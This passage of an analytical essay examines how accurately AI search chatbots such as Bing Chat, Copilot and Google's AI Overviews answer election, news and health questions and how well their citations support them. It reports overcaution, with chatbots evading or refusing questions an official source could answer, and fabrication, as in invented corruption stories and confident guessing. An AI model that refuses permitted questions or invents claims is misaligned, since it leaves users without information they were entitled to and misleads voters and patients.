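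The researchers' records might narrow down the cause a little. According to their final report, they saved the search query that Bing Chat produced from each question, along with the answer and its links. If so, anyone could check whether that query left out "Bavaria". But their earlier publication describes these as queries that Bing Chat *recommended*, which could be suggestions for what to search next. By either account, the records leave out the text that the model received, so nobody can tell whether it was given a bad passage or misread a good one.

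Engineers with access to a system's logs can do much better. The program in *From Logs to Faults* measures each stage, for example by checking how closely the best passage matches the question. A late stage can look faulty because of an earlier mistake, so instead of picking the first stage that looks bad, the program passes all the measurements to classifiers trained on runs in which the faulty stage was known. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) also repairs the answer. If a sensible query brought back nothing relevant, it rewrites the query and searches again. If the evidence was sufficient but the model reasoned badly, it keeps the documents and repeats the reasoning from the point of the error. Only Microsoft could have run a diagnosis like this on Bing Chat's 4%.

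### One question, thirteen times

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat in German 13 times which candidates were running in the 2023 Hesse election. The question is easy for a search engine, and the correct names were online throughout the study, but Bing Chat answered correctly only about a fifth of the time. Within two weeks, it switched from outdated names to the correct ones and back. Its first answer, on 21 August, also gave the election date as 28 January 2023, almost seven months earlier.

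Bing Chat did no better on a similar question, about each party's top candidate. AlgorithmWatch's first publication reported that it had never answered this question correctly. The final report, which used more data, counted three correct answers out of 13. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 54%, but the results are still enough to show that the chatbot was unreliable on a question with a simple, published answer.

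AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics attribute the variation to the chatbot's "stochastic nature". This is part of the explanation, since a language model normally chooses each piece of text with some randomness. But the search can vary too. The software may write a different query each time, Bing's ranking changes from day to day, and Microsoft appeared to be testing several versions of the product at once. The researchers used a new browser with no search history for every question, so personalisation is an unlikely cause. Separating the model's randomness from changes in the search would require storing one set of search results and running the model on it repeatedly. Walters and colleagues used stored results in this way, and set the randomness to zero where the provider allowed it.

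Asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to check an answer. In Hesse, a second attempt would usually have produced another wrong list.

### Rice's theorem

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics base their claim that errors are inevitable on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

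The proof starts with a property that some program G has and that a program which runs forever without producing anything lacks. (If the endless program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) For any program A and any input, we can write a new program that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like G. The new program has the property if and only if A stops. An algorithm that could always detect the property could therefore always tell whether A stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

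Naming the right CDU candidate for Hesse when asked is a property of this kind, so no algorithm can sort all possible programs into those that do it and those that don't. But a one-line program that prints "Boris Rhein", the correct name, whatever anyone types clearly has an error rate of zero on this question. The theorem therefore can't imply a minimum error rate above zero.

The argument goes wrong by extending the same limitation from programs to "the appropriate processing of semantics" in language, so that language models, which only approximate meaning, must make errors. In Rice's theorem, the semantics of a program is the function it computes, which is unrelated to what a sentence about Hesse means. Even if every approximation contains some error, the error could affect one answer in three or one in a billion. The two organisations' own test results are much better evidence about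 Bing Chat than the theorem.

### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more useful argument in two parts, one for each of two stages of training. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that, roughly,

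error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − miscalibration.

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies, and it tends to be small after this stage. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is also tiny. That leaves the difficulty of judging which answers are valid, and birthdays follow no pattern that would help. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text was true.

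Errors are still avoidable, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They limit their claim to models that have been through only this first stage. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The second part explains why later training doesn't get rid of the guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a date with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so developers who tune their models to score well on these tests train them to guess. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

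The remedy is to change how tests are scored. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure can expect half a point, so it should answer. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt this rule, because a separate test for hallucination would have little effect alongside dozens of others that reward guessing.

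They also say that their analysis covers models that search. Search weakens the first part, because the software may be able to fetch a page giving a birthday that appeared once in the training text. In tests by Walters and colleagues, Luna answered about 23% of open questions about recent changes correctly without search. With its own web search, it got 93.5% right, not counting questions it declined. The second part still applies, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and a model that has learned to guess will guess. The corruption stories fit this description, although nobody outside Microsoft knows how the company trained or tested Bing Chat.

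There is some evidence that letting a model abstain makes it accept fewer false claims. Walters and colleagues ended most of their prompts by requiring a verdict, with "cannot verify" as one of the options. In a separate check, this ending reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points. It also forced the model to commit to a clear verdict, so the option to abstain may not explain the whole reduction.

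Google described a related approach in 2025. It trains the model behind AI Mode with rewards for statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the fetched material. This should discourage the model from making things up when the search finds nothing. It would do less to prevent an answer like the one about PayPal's chief executive, which was backed by an article on the company's own website.

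## Whether the cited pages support the answer

A reader who sees a link at the end of a sentence may assume that the source is good, that it supports the sentence, and that the sentence is true. Any of these can be true without the others. The outdated answer about PayPal's chief executive was supported by a good source but was no longer correct. Bing Chat invented corruption stories and cited respectable sources that did not support them. A chatbot can also state a correct fact from its training and attach an irrelevant link, so the reader can't confirm the fact from the link.

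Support is the easiest of the three to test, because a person or program only has to compare a sentence with the page it cites and doesn't need to know whether either is true.

### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

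Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about a museum. The first says the museum opens at ten and cites its website, which confirms this, and a travel blog, which doesn't mention opening hours. The second says entry is free and cites a news article that doesn't mention the price. The third says the café is on the top floor and cites nothing. Only the first sentence has full support, so recall is one in three. Only one of the three links supports its sentence, so precision is also one in three. The chatbot could raise its recall by attaching dozens of links to every sentence, since one of them might support it, but its precision would fall sharply.

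When cited pages together support a sentence that none of them fully supports alone, each link still counts towards precision. For example, if one page confirms that entry is free and another that the café is on the top floor, both links count for a sentence that states both facts.

Liu and his co-authors put 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots in early 2023 and paid 34 people to judge the answers. The judges also rated how useful each answer seemed.

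| System | Recall | Precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the least useful answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that both results came from its habit of copying. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate, but the sentences didn't answer the question. The paper reports a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness, but this seems to rest on only four data points, since the four pairs of averages in the table are enough to reproduce it.

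Search chatbots have changed a great deal since 2023, but weak citations persist. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested them along with "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. It found citation accuracy of only 40% to 80% in the research tools. Systems that listed many sources often didn't cite some of them for any statement, so a long list could make an answer look better supported than it was.

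### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the cited pages support Google's AI Overviews. In March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. They used Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, to split each answer into single factual claims and compare every claim with the text of all the pages that the answer cited. They could check 98,020 claims from 7,491 answers.

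| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A cited page says the same thing | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support the claim in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby) |
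| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

If the first two labels count as support, the cited pages supported 89.0% of claims. Another 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and 7.0% did not appear in any cited page. Claims in this last group can still be true. For example, AXS may well have been selling the tickets, but a reader could not have learned that from the links.

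Some of the 11% reflects the limits of the test. The software did not read pages on social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If every incorrect or omitted claim in an answer that cited such a site had support there, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is too generous, because *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that in a system that cites YouTube videos, between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 claims lacked support in the cited video, depending on the topic and the strictness of the test. Weather searches were also a problem, because Google takes live temperatures from a data feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the software fetched the cited forecast page. Only 48% of the claims in the "Climate" category, which was mostly weather searches, passed.

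Other weaknesses could make the summaries look better than they are. In a check of 100 answers, the program that split them into claims missed about 17% of the facts. In the paper's example, an answer about the American football draft, it listed 13 claims but left out ESPN, one of the channels showing the event. People also checked 100 of the program's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. One of those was among the 20 "clear" verdicts, and one mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. If 5% of all the "clear" verdicts missed an unsupported claim, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15%.

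### From claims to answers

People read whole answers, and an answer with a dozen claims has a dozen chances to go wrong. The answers that Xu and colleagues checked had about 13 claims each. If every claim had an 11% chance of lacking support, whatever happened to the others, the chance that all 13 had support would be

0.89^13 ≈ 0.22.

About 78% of answers would then contain at least one unsupported claim.

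The actual figure is lower, at 58.1%. In the other 3,141 of the 7,491 answers (41.9%), every claim had support. The calculation overshoots mainly because it assumes that claims fail independently, when a single problem can leave several claims in the same answer unsupported. Examples are poor search results, a weather page that has changed, and a Facebook post that the software couldn't read. The affected answers had about 2.5 unsupported claims each, compared with 1.9 if failures had been independent. In 64 answers, no claim had support. Variation in answer length also lowers the figure slightly, because short answers have fewer claims that could fail.

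"One claim in nine" and "nearly three answers in five" therefore describe the same results. The second figure is closer to what a reader encounters, but it makes the typical answer sound worse than it is, because half of the answers had support for at least 93% of their claims. An error in the remaining claim or two might be only a nuisance, such as the wrong channel for a football draft, or it could be dangerous, such as the wrong dose of a drug.

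### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result from their September 2026 test. Its 3,611 questions came from HealthBench, a collection OpenAI made for testing medical answers. They are long for web searches, with a median of 31 words, and some consist of several turns of a conversation. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point, with its links, as one statement. Of the 24,060 statements, 17.8% were headings or conversational text, and 20.8% were factual claims with no link. For another 10.9%, the software could not read at least one cited page and found no support in the others. That left 12,175 statements, about half. A program called HallOumi, which classifies statements as supported or unsupported, found support for 47.1% of these.

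HallOumi was stricter than people. Two researchers judged 100 of the statements and considered 67 supported, and HallOumi agreed on 51 of those, or 76.1%. Of the 33 that they considered unsupported, it agreed on 30, or 90.9%. These figures allow a correction. If the true share of supported statements is *s*, HallOumi should mark 76.1% of the supported ones and 9.1% of the rest as supported:

0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*) = 0.471.

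Solving for *s* gives 56.7%. The correction depends on only 100 judgements, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Each researcher judged a different set of statements, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

In answer to a parent whose child had bumped their head, one AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake. None of the pages cited for that instruction contained it.

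The 56.7% covers only statements that had a link. Recall, as Liu and his co-authors defined it, also counts factual statements without a link as failures. Including those gives a recall of roughly 40%, lower than their judges found for Bing Chat in 2023. The comparison is crude because the questions were different and a program did most of the judging, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away.

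Answers to high-risk questions, where a mistake could do more harm, had no links more often than answers to low-risk ones (17.6% versus 6.4%). Question length explains part of this gap, which narrows to 7.5% versus 4.3% among single questions of 44 words or fewer.

### Why 89% and 57% can both be right

The two studies tested the same product within six months of each other, and the difference in their questions explains some of the gap between their results. More than half of the trending searches were about sport, and an answer about a match consists largely of names, dates and places that a page either contains or doesn't. A question about symptoms calls for an explanation that draws on several pages. Liu and his co-authors saw a similar pattern in 2023, when average recall was 63.4% for questions with a short factual answer and 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

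But the length and difficulty of the health questions made little difference. The share of statements that HallOumi found to be supported rose from 47.1% to 49.9% for the shorter, single questions, and to 52.2% for the questions that needed the least medical knowledge. The subject of health doesn't explain the low support either, because Xu and colleagues found more support in health answers than in any other category, at 94.8%. However, that figure comes from only 74 answers to trending searches, which may have little in common with a patient's description of a problem.

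Much of the gap probably comes from the methods, and the most important difference may be which pages the researchers checked. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the answer, which shows whether Google's summary goes beyond its sources. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages linked to each statement, which shows whether someone who follows the link will find the claim there. An answer that states a fact correctly but attaches the wrong one of its eight links passes the first test and fails the second.

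The studies also differed in what they counted as a claim. Xu and his co-authors told Grok to leave out advice, instructions and recommendations, since these aren't strictly true or false. Much of a health answer is advice. Their method would probably have skipped the instruction to keep the child awake, so that instruction could not have counted against Google.

The two programs also apply different standards. HallOumi splits a page into overlapping sections and checks whether any one section supports the whole sentence. It can therefore mark a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages as unsupported, although the sentence would count as supported under the 2023 definition of recall. Correcting for strictness alone adds nearly ten percentage points. Oumi, which makes HallOumi, also used it to analyze AI Overviews and found support for 67%, as *The New York Times* reported in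 April 2026. That is about halfway between the two academic results before correction, which suggests that the choice of program matters about as much as the choice of questions.

Unreachable pages don't explain the gap, and may make it look smaller than it is. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if its only source was a social media post that their software had not read, which makes Google look worse. Agnoli and colleagues excluded such statements. Their uncorrected figure of 47.1% would rise to 56% if all of the excluded statements were counted as supported, and fall to 39% if none were.

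Both teams have published their data, so someone could apply each method to the other's answers and find out how much of the difference in results comes from Google rather than from the methods. Until then, the health study is the better guide for a patient deciding whether to trust a particular link. For how often Google's summaries of topical searches add claims found in none of their sources, the larger study is better evidence.

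### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Answers with better support seem likely to be more accurate on the whole. Agnoli and colleagues could test this because each HealthBench question comes with a physician-written list of points that a good answer should make or avoid. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to grade the answers against 41,180 of these criteria. The AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had listed specific false or dangerous claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the answers to those questions made at least one. One such claim is that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

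How well the cited pages supported an answer was almost unrelated to the answer's combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers with citations scored 39.2%, about the same as the 40.4% for answers without any.

The researchers suggest three explanations. The web pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so following them closely doesn't help. Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then look for matching pages, a possibility that Microsoft's account of Bing also leaves open.

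Another possible explanation is that the test was unlikely to detect a relationship even if one existed. Of the accuracy points that answers lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted, and an omitted statement has no citation to check. Both measurements were also noisy, which pushes a correlation towards zero. An average answer had only about four statements that HallOumi could score, and HallOumi's scores differed from people's judgments on 19 of the 100 statements they checked. For the shorter questions, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06. The result is good evidence that well-cited health answers are not much more complete than badly cited ones, but weaker evidence that citation support is unrelated to whether an answer's statements are true.

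Physicians could mark each statement as true or false to test whether statements supported by the cited pages are true more often than the rest.

### Whether the sources are any good

Researchers disagree about whether Google's AI Overviews cite better or worse sources than its ordinary results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI Overviews cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones. Xu and colleagues found the opposite: cited sites had an average credibility score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for sites on the first page of results.

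Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that sorts news outlets and other media into high, medium and low credibility. The researchers merged the last two groups, so "low credibility" in their results includes sites that are merely inconsistent or not very open about who runs them, as well as those that promote conspiracy theories. The ratings covered only 18.7% of the links in AI Overviews and 20.8% of the ordinary results. The 11,372 searches came mostly from older collections of questions from Google, Microsoft and Quora, and the researchers ran them in up to 243 countries in late 2024 and the second half of 2025.

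Xu and colleagues used a score called PC1, which combines several expert and public ratings of news sites into a number between 0 and 1. Reuters scores 1.0, *The New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. PC1 covered 60% of the cited links and 49% of those on the first page. The researchers argue that a continuous score captures differences that broad categories miss.

That is true, but it doesn't seem to be the reason for the disagreement. When Xu and his co-authors repeated their analysis with a factuality rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, the cited sources still came out ahead. What matters more is which links they compared. Their first pages contained about 32 links each, far more than a traditional list of ten results, and half of the links led to social media, video sites and forums. Only 14% of the links in AI Overviews did. The advantage disappears when the comparison is limited to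 links near the top of the page:

| Ordinary links compared | Average score of AI Overview sources | Average score of ordinary links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The AI Overview scores vary slightly because each row includes only searches with enough rated links.)

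Another of their checks supports this. When they used their own PC1 score again but kept only the sites that a third rating system also covered, the gap shrank to 0.008.

The health study fits this pattern. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in the summaries with the first five ordinary results, judging each page on six criteria, including whether it named a qualified author, disclosed its funding and gave a date. The ordinary results did slightly better on four of the six. They also included more pages from the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, while the summaries cited more from commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline.

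People who would have read the first few links are therefore getting sources of about the same quality from an AI Overview, or slightly worse ones for health. People who would have scrolled down to the videos and forum posts are probably getting better sources. This doesn't fully explain the result Aral and his co-authors reported, since they also used the whole first page. But their searches, countries and dates differed, and four-fifths of the links they collected had no rating.

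Ratings of whole sites are also weak evidence about individual pages. For example, they would not show that a machine had written a page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) estimate in *Synthetic Sources?* that machines wrote about 16% of the sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support for the claims were largely independent, so a summary built from better websites would not necessarily represent them more faithfully.

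### Copilot and the 200 news articles

Neither of the large 2026 studies tested Microsoft's Copilot, but the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University included it in a well-known test, which Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described in March 2025. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight chatbots an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

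The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Some chatbots named the right article but gave a useless link, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Agreements between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee better results. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI.

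Copilot was the only chatbot that declined more often than it answered. According to TechSpot, it declined 104 of the 200 queries. Of its 96 answers, 16 were completely correct, 14 partly correct and 66 completely wrong. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, so lack of access does not explain its poor results. Copilot uses the same software as Bing to collect pages, so a publisher that blocked it would also disappear from Bing's results.

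Declining to answer is better than inventing a source, and Copilot gave fewer wrong answers than ChatGPT partly because it gave fewer answers. But more than two-thirds of the answers it did give were completely wrong, so it did not reliably decline when it couldn't identify an article.

The test was unusual because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. A chatbot that turns the request into a short search query may lose the exact wording that would find the article. The researchers chose excerpts that led to the article on Google but might not have done so on Bing, and they ran each query only once. The test measured how well chatbots trace quotations, though reports such as TechSpot's often shorten the result to a claim that AI search is wrong 60% of the time. A chatbot could fail this test and still cite suitable pages for an ordinary question.

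The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok credit news sources by asking them about 2,267 news events in Canada. The answers linked to Canadian news sites but rarely named the newsrooms that had done the reporting, so a reader would usually have to follow a link to find out who had reported the story.

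## Accuracy and evasion in answers about elections and news

Testers must already know the right answer to judge whether a chatbot's answer is true, and not only whether its sources support it. This is one reason they often ask about elections. Authorities publish the dates, deadlines and names on the ballot, so a wrong answer is usually easy to recognise. A wrong answer can also keep someone from voting. Answers about news are harder to grade because journalists can reasonably disagree about what a fair answer has to include.

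A chatbot can avoid being wrong by not answering, and the way a test counts these non-answers makes a large difference to its result.

### Three elections in the autumn of 2023

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics studied Bing Chat's answers about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election two weeks later. They held a workshop where political scientists, other academics and journalists from regional broadcasters suggested what voters might ask. They used these suggestions to write 3,515 questions in several languages. Some covered basics such as how to vote, who was standing and the poll results. Others were about the parties' positions, individual candidates or the Aiwanger leaflet.

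The researchers' software imitated voters by opening a new browser for every question, connecting through a Swiss or German internet address, setting the language and country to match, and typing the question into Bing Chat's public web page. It kept the chatbot's default "Balanced" style. Microsoft later recommended the stricter "Precise" style for sensitive topics, but "Balanced" remained the default, and most people probably used it.

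Bing kept interrupting the software with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors, and the researchers could ask only 867 of their questions. They asked many of these repeatedly and, between 21 August and 2 October, collected 5,759 conversations of one question and one answer each. Thirteen people graded 1,374 of them. Each grader worked alone and consulted a second only when unsure, so we don't know how often two graders would have agreed.

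The last column below is my own calculation from the study's counts. It leaves out the evasive answers.

| Group | Graded | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Errors among the non-evasive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 1,374 | 416 (30%) | 538 (39%) | 420 (31%) | 50% |
| German | 792 | 221 (28%) | 279 (35%) | 292 (37%) | 57% |
| French | 323 | 60 (19%) | 187 (58%) | 76 (24%) | 56% |
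| English | 259 | 135 (52%) | 72 (28%) | 52 (20%) | 28% |
| Switzerland | 744 | 129 (17%) | 382 (51%) | 233 (31%) | 64% |
| Bavaria | 359 | 150 (42%) | 113 (31%) | 96 (27%) | 39% |
| Hesse | 271 | 137 (51%) | 43 (16%) | 91 (34%) | 40% |

(One passage in the study gives 30% for errors and 31% for accurate answers. The counts in its charts show that these are the wrong way round.)

The graders marked 326 answers as misleading (plausible errors) and 159 as nonsensical (invented ones), including 65 that they marked as both. They also found 103 answers politically unbalanced, typically when a question asked for a judgement and Bing Chat repeated a party's phrases without attributing them.

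Results varied a lot between questions, and even between attempts at the same question. The researchers asked 27 times in German who would be elected to the Swiss Federal Council that year. Bing Chat answered correctly 11 times, evaded the question three times and made an error 13 times. Its answers to questions the researchers asked daily didn't noticeably improve as the elections approached, although more information was becoming available.

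### What the evasions hide

Of the 836 responses in which Bing Chat answered the question directly, 420, or about half, contained an error. Summaries of the study usually say that a third were wrong because they count all of the chatbot's responses, more than a third of which did not answer the question directly.

Leaving out the evasions also removes most of the difference between French and German. Bing Chat made errors in 24% of all its French answers and 37% of its German ones, but it evaded 58% of the French questions. Of the 136 French answers that remained, 76 (56%) were wrong, almost the same rate as in German. Similarly, Hesse had a higher error rate than Bavaria only because Bing Chat evaded fewer questions about Hesse.

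This arithmetic is a little unfair to Bing Chat because the codebook counts a correct answer with a disclaimer as an evasion. The graders labeled 173 answers as having a disclaimer. Some of those also contained errors or other evasions, so at most 173 of the 538 evasions were correct answers with a disclaimer. If all 173 were, the share of wrong answers would fall to 420 out of 1,009, or 42%. The true figure for 2023 is therefore between 42% and 50%.

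When AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat about candidates in a particular Swiss canton, it sometimes replied that the parties had not announced them yet, although they had. The researchers discuss these replies among the evasions, but I would count them as errors because a voter who believed one would have been misinformed.

The researchers attribute the better results in English to Bing Chat, an American product, working less well in other languages. The size of the gap makes this plausible, but they used French only for Switzerland, where the results were worst overall and a question about candidates can involve 26 cantons. It is hard to separate the effects of language and country without asking the same questions in each language for each election.

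### Microsoft's corrections

The researchers retested Bing Chat in November 2023, after Microsoft said it had corrected some of the answers. They asked the six questions they had sent to Microsoft, entering each at least twice, and 14 others that the company had not seen.

Some of the corrections were real, such as those to the Bavarian polling figures and the story of the Aiwanger leaflet. In other cases Bing Chat had stopped answering. It did this for questions about Telegram channels and for a question about Aiwanger that Microsoft hadn't seen, where it declined to say anything about him and referred the researchers to news sources. When an evasion replaces a factual error, the error rate falls, but no more voters get a correct answer.

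Bing Chat still invented corruption stories and confused Swiss candidates, parties and cantons. AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*, a short summary of the project, concludes that "little had changed" and that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem. This seems too harsh, because answers on three of the six topics had improved, if we count the refusals about Telegram. A few dozen answers collected by hand also can't establish what a company is able to do. The results show that Microsoft had corrected answers on particular topics without making the chatbot reliable on elections in general.

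### When a chatbot should stay silent

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics accept that evasion can be the right response. For example, they wanted Bing Chat to avoid recommending a party, and it sometimes did so by explaining that it had to remain neutral. Declining to answer is also better than guessing when the search has found nothing reliable.

A chatbot can avoid guessing without refusing to answer. Suppose a voter asks why people are accusing a candidate of corruption, and the chatbot's search finds no accusations. "I found no reports of such accusations" corrects the assumption in the question and is more useful than "I can't help with that", which leaves the voter wondering whether there is something to hide. Both answers would probably count as evasions under the codebook, since neither explains the accusations.

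A chatbot should be surer of an answer before giving it when a mistake would do more harm. If a wrong registration deadline does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed implies that a chatbot should give a deadline only if it is at least 90% sure. It could be less cautious about a candidate's previous job. By this standard, Bing Chat was far too willing to answer, since it was wrong about half the time when it answered directly. It also evaded some questions that it should have answered because an official source had the answer, such as who was on the ballot.

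When a chatbot declines to answer a question about an election, the harm depends on what the voter does next. A refusal with a link to the election authority delays the voter by a minute, but a refusal alone may lead them to give up or turn to a worse source. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that chatbots informed people about political issues about as well as internet searches did. If so, a voter who searches instead loses little, but is not obviously safer. The finding may not apply to polling hours or deadlines, where one wrong detail could keep someone from voting.

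Microsoft's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes how the company handled the Dutch, Czech and Irish elections in the second half of 2025. Microsoft restricted generated answers on "certain types of election-related content" and directed people to official sources and information panels. As described, this policy is better than the bare refusals of 2023. But the report doesn't specify which questions the restriction covers or how often Bing withheld an answer. Microsoft does count its interventions in searches about the war in Ukraine, which affected more than 960,000 queries worldwide in the same six months, so a similar count for elections should be possible.

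Google also holds back on current affairs. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC considered including AI Overviews in a test of AI answers. They decided against it because Google often showed no summary for news questions, including most of the 30 they planned to ask, according to their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Readers who get no summary still have the ordinary links, while a refusal in a separate chatbot may leave them with nothing.

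Chatbots now rarely refuse to answer questions about the news. In the EBU and BBC test, they declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. The two organisations also cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which the non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. The EBU and BBC see this as a problem because the chatbots now answer whether or not they have good information. But their companion toolkit for developers lists "refusal to answer legitimate news questions" as a fault, along with "over-confident tone".

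### The dispute over test interfaces

AlgorithmWatch repeated its election test in 2024, this time with CASM Technology. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes how the researchers asked Copilot, Google's Gemini chatbot and two versions of ChatGPT 512 questions about the September elections in the German states of Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. They asked the questions several times a day and collected 107,021 answers between 29 July and 12 August.

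The new categories corrected a weakness of the old codebook by separating "refusal" from "caution" and allowing an answer to be both accurate and cautious. "Incomplete" covered correct answers that left out something crucial, such as some of the candidates. Marsh reports that chatbots had become more accurate in some respects, cited their sources better and blocked more election questions. Only GPT-3.5, the older version of ChatGPT, had no better safeguards than before. Marsh still considered all the chatbots unsuitable as a source of political information.

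Microsoft responded that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results and that the company was monitoring the elections to improve its systems. OpenAI did not reply. Google objected to the researchers' use of Gemini's API, which lets other software send questions to the model. Ordinary users would go through Gemini's app or website instead. Google said that the false answers could not be reproduced there, and that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in the company's own tests.

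This is a fair objection to any claim about what voters saw, because a company can add instructions, filters and search to its public product that the programming interface lacks. But Google said that Gemini would have refused to answer, not that it would have answered correctly. The test still shows what the model does without the filter, which matters if the filter fails to recognise a question it should block. Other companies also build products on such interfaces, and their customers may not have Google's filter. The evidence that the filter worked came from Google's in-house tests, so outsiders had to trust the company or repeat the test on the website.

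The 2023 study used the public page, which gave more realistic results than a programming interface would have. But CAPTCHAs cut the list of questions by three-quarters, and six weeks of work produced 5,759 conversations. In 2024, AlgorithmWatch and CASM used a programming interface and collected almost 19 times as many in about two weeks, which shows why researchers are tempted to use one. A sensible compromise would be to run the large test through the interface and repeat a random sample on the public page to see how often the answers differ.

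Even the public page may give different users different answers. Many real users have a search history and an account, which the simulated voters of 2023 lacked. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is studying such differences. Its researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If the variation is large, a single error rate for each chatbot will be too simple, because some groups of voters may get worse answers than others.

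### 2,709 answers about the news

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The broadcasters chose 30 questions from their audiences' searches, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" and "Who is the Pope?", and put them to the free versions of Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. In total, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The main results leave out extra questions that some broadcasters added.

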